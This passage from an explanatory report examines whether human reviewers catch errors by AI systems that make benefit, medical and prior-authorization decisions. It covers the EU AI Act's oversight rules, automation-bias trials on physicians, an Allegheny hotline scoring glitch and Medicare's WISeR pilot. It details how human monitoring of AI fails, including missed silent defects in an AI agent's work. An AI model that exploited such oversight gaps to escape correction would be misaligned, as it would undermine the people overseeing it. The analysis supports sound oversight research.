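It seems to matter more whether the person and the system had different information. The Colorado teams knew about the new allegation, and the score summarised a history that would have taken them time to piece together. The Wisconsin formula summarised a few facts that the judge could probably see at a glance. In Sweden, two radiologists looked at the same image, so the second often had little to add, and the software could take over most second readings without a clear loss.

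The tools also depended to different degrees on people choosing to use them. The Swedish software assigned readers automatically. In Colorado, looking up the score was a routine part of a meeting. British doctors had to remember to pick up a different stethoscope during a busy appointment.

None of these trials fairly tests full replacement in child protection or bail. The researchers in Colorado and Wisconsin estimated how a system would have done alone, but both systems used much less information than the people they were compared with. In Colorado this was deliberate. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers used the score well partly because they knew what it left out, and so where their own judgement was needed. A supporter of replacement could object that withholding the allegation from a system is a poor way to test whether it needs people. To settle this, researchers would have to give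 the system the caller's account too and see whether the teams could still improve on its choices.

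## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Agencies that use AI for resource decisions often promise that a person will check the output before anyone loses out. This check helps only if the person notices when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do by giving doctors deliberately bad advice, and a software fault at an American child-abuse hotline created an accidental test.

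### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits or credit. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the article as amended in 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

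These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed the dates partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late.

Article 14 concerns what reviewers are able to do and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the duty on developers and does not deal properly with design and working conditions, which also lead people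 to rely too much on a system. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals, explains that organisations using the systems must also appoint qualified staff with the authority and technical means to switch a system off.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on Shufa* lists three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the system recommends.

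The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA supplied only a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. But the bank refused almost every time the score was low, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. The court treated the score itself as an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it.

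The ruling depends on how much a score influences the decision, not on whether the score is right. If a bank's staff follow 98% of scores, they may be approving them without thinking, or the scores may be good. One can only tell which by checking the scores against the correct answers.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make matters worse. An agency that could not defend a flawed system on its merits can adopt it anyway by promising that staff will check the results. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output.

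Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The objection holds even if reviewers catch some errors. If they catch a third of the errors while the public believes they catch nearly all, the agency still gets credit for protection it isn't providing. But the amount of harm the policies do depends on how many errors reviewers actually catch and how many they add.

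### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Suppose a system makes 1,000 benefit decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 3% of the right ones. The review removes 25 errors but adds about 28, so the total rises slightly.

In general, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and f the share of its right decisions that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

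e × c > (1 − e) × f.

The table shows how high f can be before a reviewer who fixes half of the errors does more harm than good.

| System's error rate | Highest tolerable share of right decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who reverses 3% of correct decisions improves the results of a system that is wrong 10% of the time but worsens those of a system that is wrong 5% of the time. So as systems improve, reviewers have to become more careful to avoid making the results worse.

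*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that doctors often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit those impressions.

An agency can make review more likely to help by choosing which decisions to review. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 decisions are refusals, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them. If the same reviewer checks only the refusals, they correct 15 errors and wrongly overturn about 8 correct decisions, so total errors fall from 50 to about 43. The reviewer also has 70% fewer decisions to check. Reviewing only refusals is even more useful if wrongly refusing someone is worse than wrongly paying someone, because every new error the reviewer introduces is in the applicant's favour.

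### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers have studied automation bias in medicine for more than 20 years. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In a 2003 study, doctors read electrocardiograms more accurately with correct advice than with none, but far less accurately with wrong advice.

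In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

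Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Since the advice contained errors in only half of the flawed group's cases, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, physicians who received a wrong answer still chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time.

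Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. ChatGPT-4o is far behind current models, though that matters less than usual here because the researchers wrote the errors into the advice. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but doctors would still have to notice them.

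In 2026 the same researchers tested a remedy on 72 physicians, again with planted errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes two prompts that some of the physicians saw alongside ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The first gave the model's accuracy on a standard test. The second showed a coloured traffic light and a rating of the specific recommendation, which was the average of ratings by three other language models. Physicians who saw the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

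The gain is encouraging, but other models can probably detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which several models may share. If three models can reliably detect wrong recommendations, a hospital could instead withhold those recommendations and have a doctor decide the cases without them. The trial did not compare the traffic light with this simpler arrangement.

### When the system gets worse

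A reviewer may also need to notice when a system they have learned to trust breaks down. In November 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised study of this problem, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which Neely (2026) summarises in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

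Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Yet if the AI was wrong every time in the last stage, each correct answer meant rejecting its advice, so participants rejected it in at least 58% of cases. They seem to have been better at doubting individual answers than at recognising that the system as a whole had failed.

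Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. In the last stage they did worse (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%). That difference may not be reliable with so few physicians, but it does not support the technique. An earlier trial with medical students, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), also found that cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors. Neely notes that the heart-sound study tested one skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that most real failures are less abrupt.

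Similar problems arise when people check an AI agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some of the agent's work contained silent defects, which gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in the work, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct their confidence. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

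The figures from these studies are not strictly comparable, but together they give a rough idea of how often people decide correctly when the system's output is wrong.

| What people were checking | Wrong outputs they rejected or fixed |
|---|---|
| Mammogram advice | 52% to 67% |
| Advice on written cases | about 62% (estimated) |
| Advice on heart sounds when the AI was always wrong | about 58% |
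| An agent's work, just after a visible failure | 50% |
| An agent's work, one correct task later | 9% |

In the studies of written cases and heart sounds, the AI was wrong in at least half of the cases where researchers tested people's vigilance. An agency would not knowingly use a system with that error rate. The last two rows are based on small numbers, but they suggest that reviewers may catch far fewer mistakes after a run of good results has reassured them.

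### A glitch on a child-abuse hotline

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from real work. Allegheny County, whose housing tool uses a similar kind of score, also has the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its child-abuse hotline. When someone reports a concern, the tool gives a score from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. For the highest scores, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

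For a time, a technical glitch caused errors in some of the facts used to calculate the score, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

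These errors arose in ordinary work, where the workers' choices affected real families, whereas the errors in the medical trials were planted. Besides the score, the workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a score of 3 for a family with a long and serious history would have looked odd.

The study is evidence against the broad claim that people defer to whatever the computer shows them, and it weakens Green's argument in settings where staff have their own evidence. But because of the selective labels problem, it can't show how many of the resulting decisions were right. Workers were less likely to follow a bad score, but they may not have caught most of the bad scores.

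### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Many insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Traditional Medicare almost never required this until January 2026, when it started a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot applies to services the government considers prone to fraud or waste, such as spinal steroid injections for back pain, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

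The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired one technology company for each state and encouraged the companies to use AI. A licensed clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. If a doctor goes ahead without submitting a request, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes how this affected Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. Curry had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February he arrived to find that he needed approval and had to come back about a month later. That one injection took ten hours of driving. His clinic then wanted him to return just to fill in a form about how he felt.

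Much of what the public knows about the pilot comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In September, the group released about 1,000 pages of government records. Two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. CMS expected an answer within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days.

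In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes a further batch from October, which contained the agency's letters to four of the six companies. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona company had sent no decision letters by late February. CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of refusals. It threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, the Ohio company, for missing two deadlines for its online portal. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog. The Arizona company blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

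### How the companies earn their money

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a service, and nothing for approving a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the agency calculates the fee for a refusal by taking the average cost of the service in the region and adjusting it by a discount, a payment rate and the company's quality score.

CMS defends this arrangement by pointing to its safeguards. A clinician reviews refusals, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company pays for handling resubmissions, can earn only one fee per patient for a given service, and loses that fee if the refusal is overturned. CMS also promises regular audits, and can suspend payments or remove a company from the pilot. It stresses that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers.

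These rules discourage refusals that a doctor is likely to challenge, but do less to discourage those that nobody challenges. EFF found in the records that a low quality score cuts a company's fees by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands. If it correctly refuses 8,000 requests, it earns $800,000. If it also wrongly refuses 2,000 requests that nobody contests, and loses 10% of its fees for poor quality, it earns 10,000 × $90, or $900,000. Only the threat of audits, suspended payments or removal would then make accuracy more profitable.

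The letters do not prove that any company refused care to earn more. But clinicians review refusals on behalf of companies that profit when a refusal stands, which is a poor way to set up an independent check.

### What human review changed in Texas

In Texas, about 62% of requests received initial approval, and the share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* takes these figures from *The Washington Post* and cautions that they cover a short period in one state. By these figures, physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that did not get approval at first, or 58%.

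The AI may have been wrong about some of those 22, and people may have corrected it. But a company could also set its software to approve only the clearest requests and send everything doubtful to a physician. In that case the 22 are not mistakes, and the system is working as a deferral rule. Some doctors may also have supplied missing documents in the meantime.

The figures also don't show that the physicians were right. They may have approved some treatment that patients didn't need, or refused some that they did. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports that private Medicare plans approve 92% of requests nationally, but those plans cover a different mix of services, so the gap does not prove that an 84% approval rate is too low.

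To find out how well the review works, CMS would need independent clinicians to judge a random sample of requests without seeing the earlier decisions. The sample should include requests that the software approved straight away, because the required review covers only refusals and can't reveal wrongful approvals. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that lawmakers asked in June for the pilot's audits and the number of refusals overturned on review. That number would be useful, but it would leave out patients who gave up.

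### Separating the software's faults from the rest

Most of WISeR's documented failures have causes other than AI, although critics often describe it as an example of AI denying people care. Unsent letters and unopened portals are administrative faults. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings that this was too soon. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Some Ohio patients waited weeks for an answer under that plan, but wrong AI judgments did not cause those delays.

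The fees would create a bad incentive even for a company that used only human reviewers. A refusal can also be correct under Medicare's coverage rules, and someone who objects to it would then need to get the rules changed.

The public knows very little about the AI's accuracy. EFF asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy and bias, and how the systems work remains unclear. The records are therefore much better support for complaints about delay than for any estimate of the AI's error rate.

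Human review also can't help patients whose doctors never send a request. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop.

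The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned the new process. The researchers could not tell whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it. Some of the drop comes from refusals and delays, but some probably comes from doctors who decided that asking for approval was not worth the trouble, and reviewers don't see those cases.

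The pilot was still running in November 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. Hanson notes that the current spending law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to cut off its funding.

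### What reviewers need

Reviewers most need information that the system lacks or has misread. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader makes care safer only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases. A WISeR clinician who reads the same documents as the software might notice that it misread a date, but would need to call the patient's doctor to learn that a scan is missing from the file. If an agency can't give its reviewers new information, it may do better to collect separate judgements and combine them by a fixed rule.

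Reviewers also need time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task, though they may have spent some of that time dealing with the defect. At six minutes a case, checking 1,000 decisions takes 100 hours. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer fixes half of the errors, each correction takes four hours, rising to 20 hours if the system is wrong 1% of the time. An agency with few staff would therefore get more from carefully reviewing the decisions most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if they are, than from quickly checking everything.

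Authority means being able to change a decision without being penalized for it. Allegheny's hotline workers overrode faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest obstacle need not stop people. Overriding a decision is harder for a reviewer whose employer loses money with each reversal. CMS could weaken that pressure by paying the reviewing clinicians itself, or by paying companies the same fee whether they approve or refuse.

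Reviewers also need feedback, and it probably has to be regular, because one round of results did not make people in the agent study less overconfident. Neely suggests planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch. An agency would need about 100 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points. It would need about 1,100 decisions that it knows to be right to estimate a 3% rate of wrongful reversals to within one point. Someone would have to remove the planted errors before they affected a real applicant.

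Planted errors test only for faults that somebody thought of. Random audits of finished cases can find others and reveal a gradual decline that no single reviewer would notice. If a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a reviewer who checks 20 cases a day will see about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. An auditor with a sample of 2,000 cases would find about 200 instead of 100.

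Nicholson Price, a law professor, would replace much of clinicians' routine review with such audits. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants developers to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight, and experts to check random samples once it is in use. This would free up clinicians' time and suit places with few clinicians. But an audit usually finds a mistake after it has affected a patient, so it can replace review beforehand only where mistakes are rare or can still be corrected.
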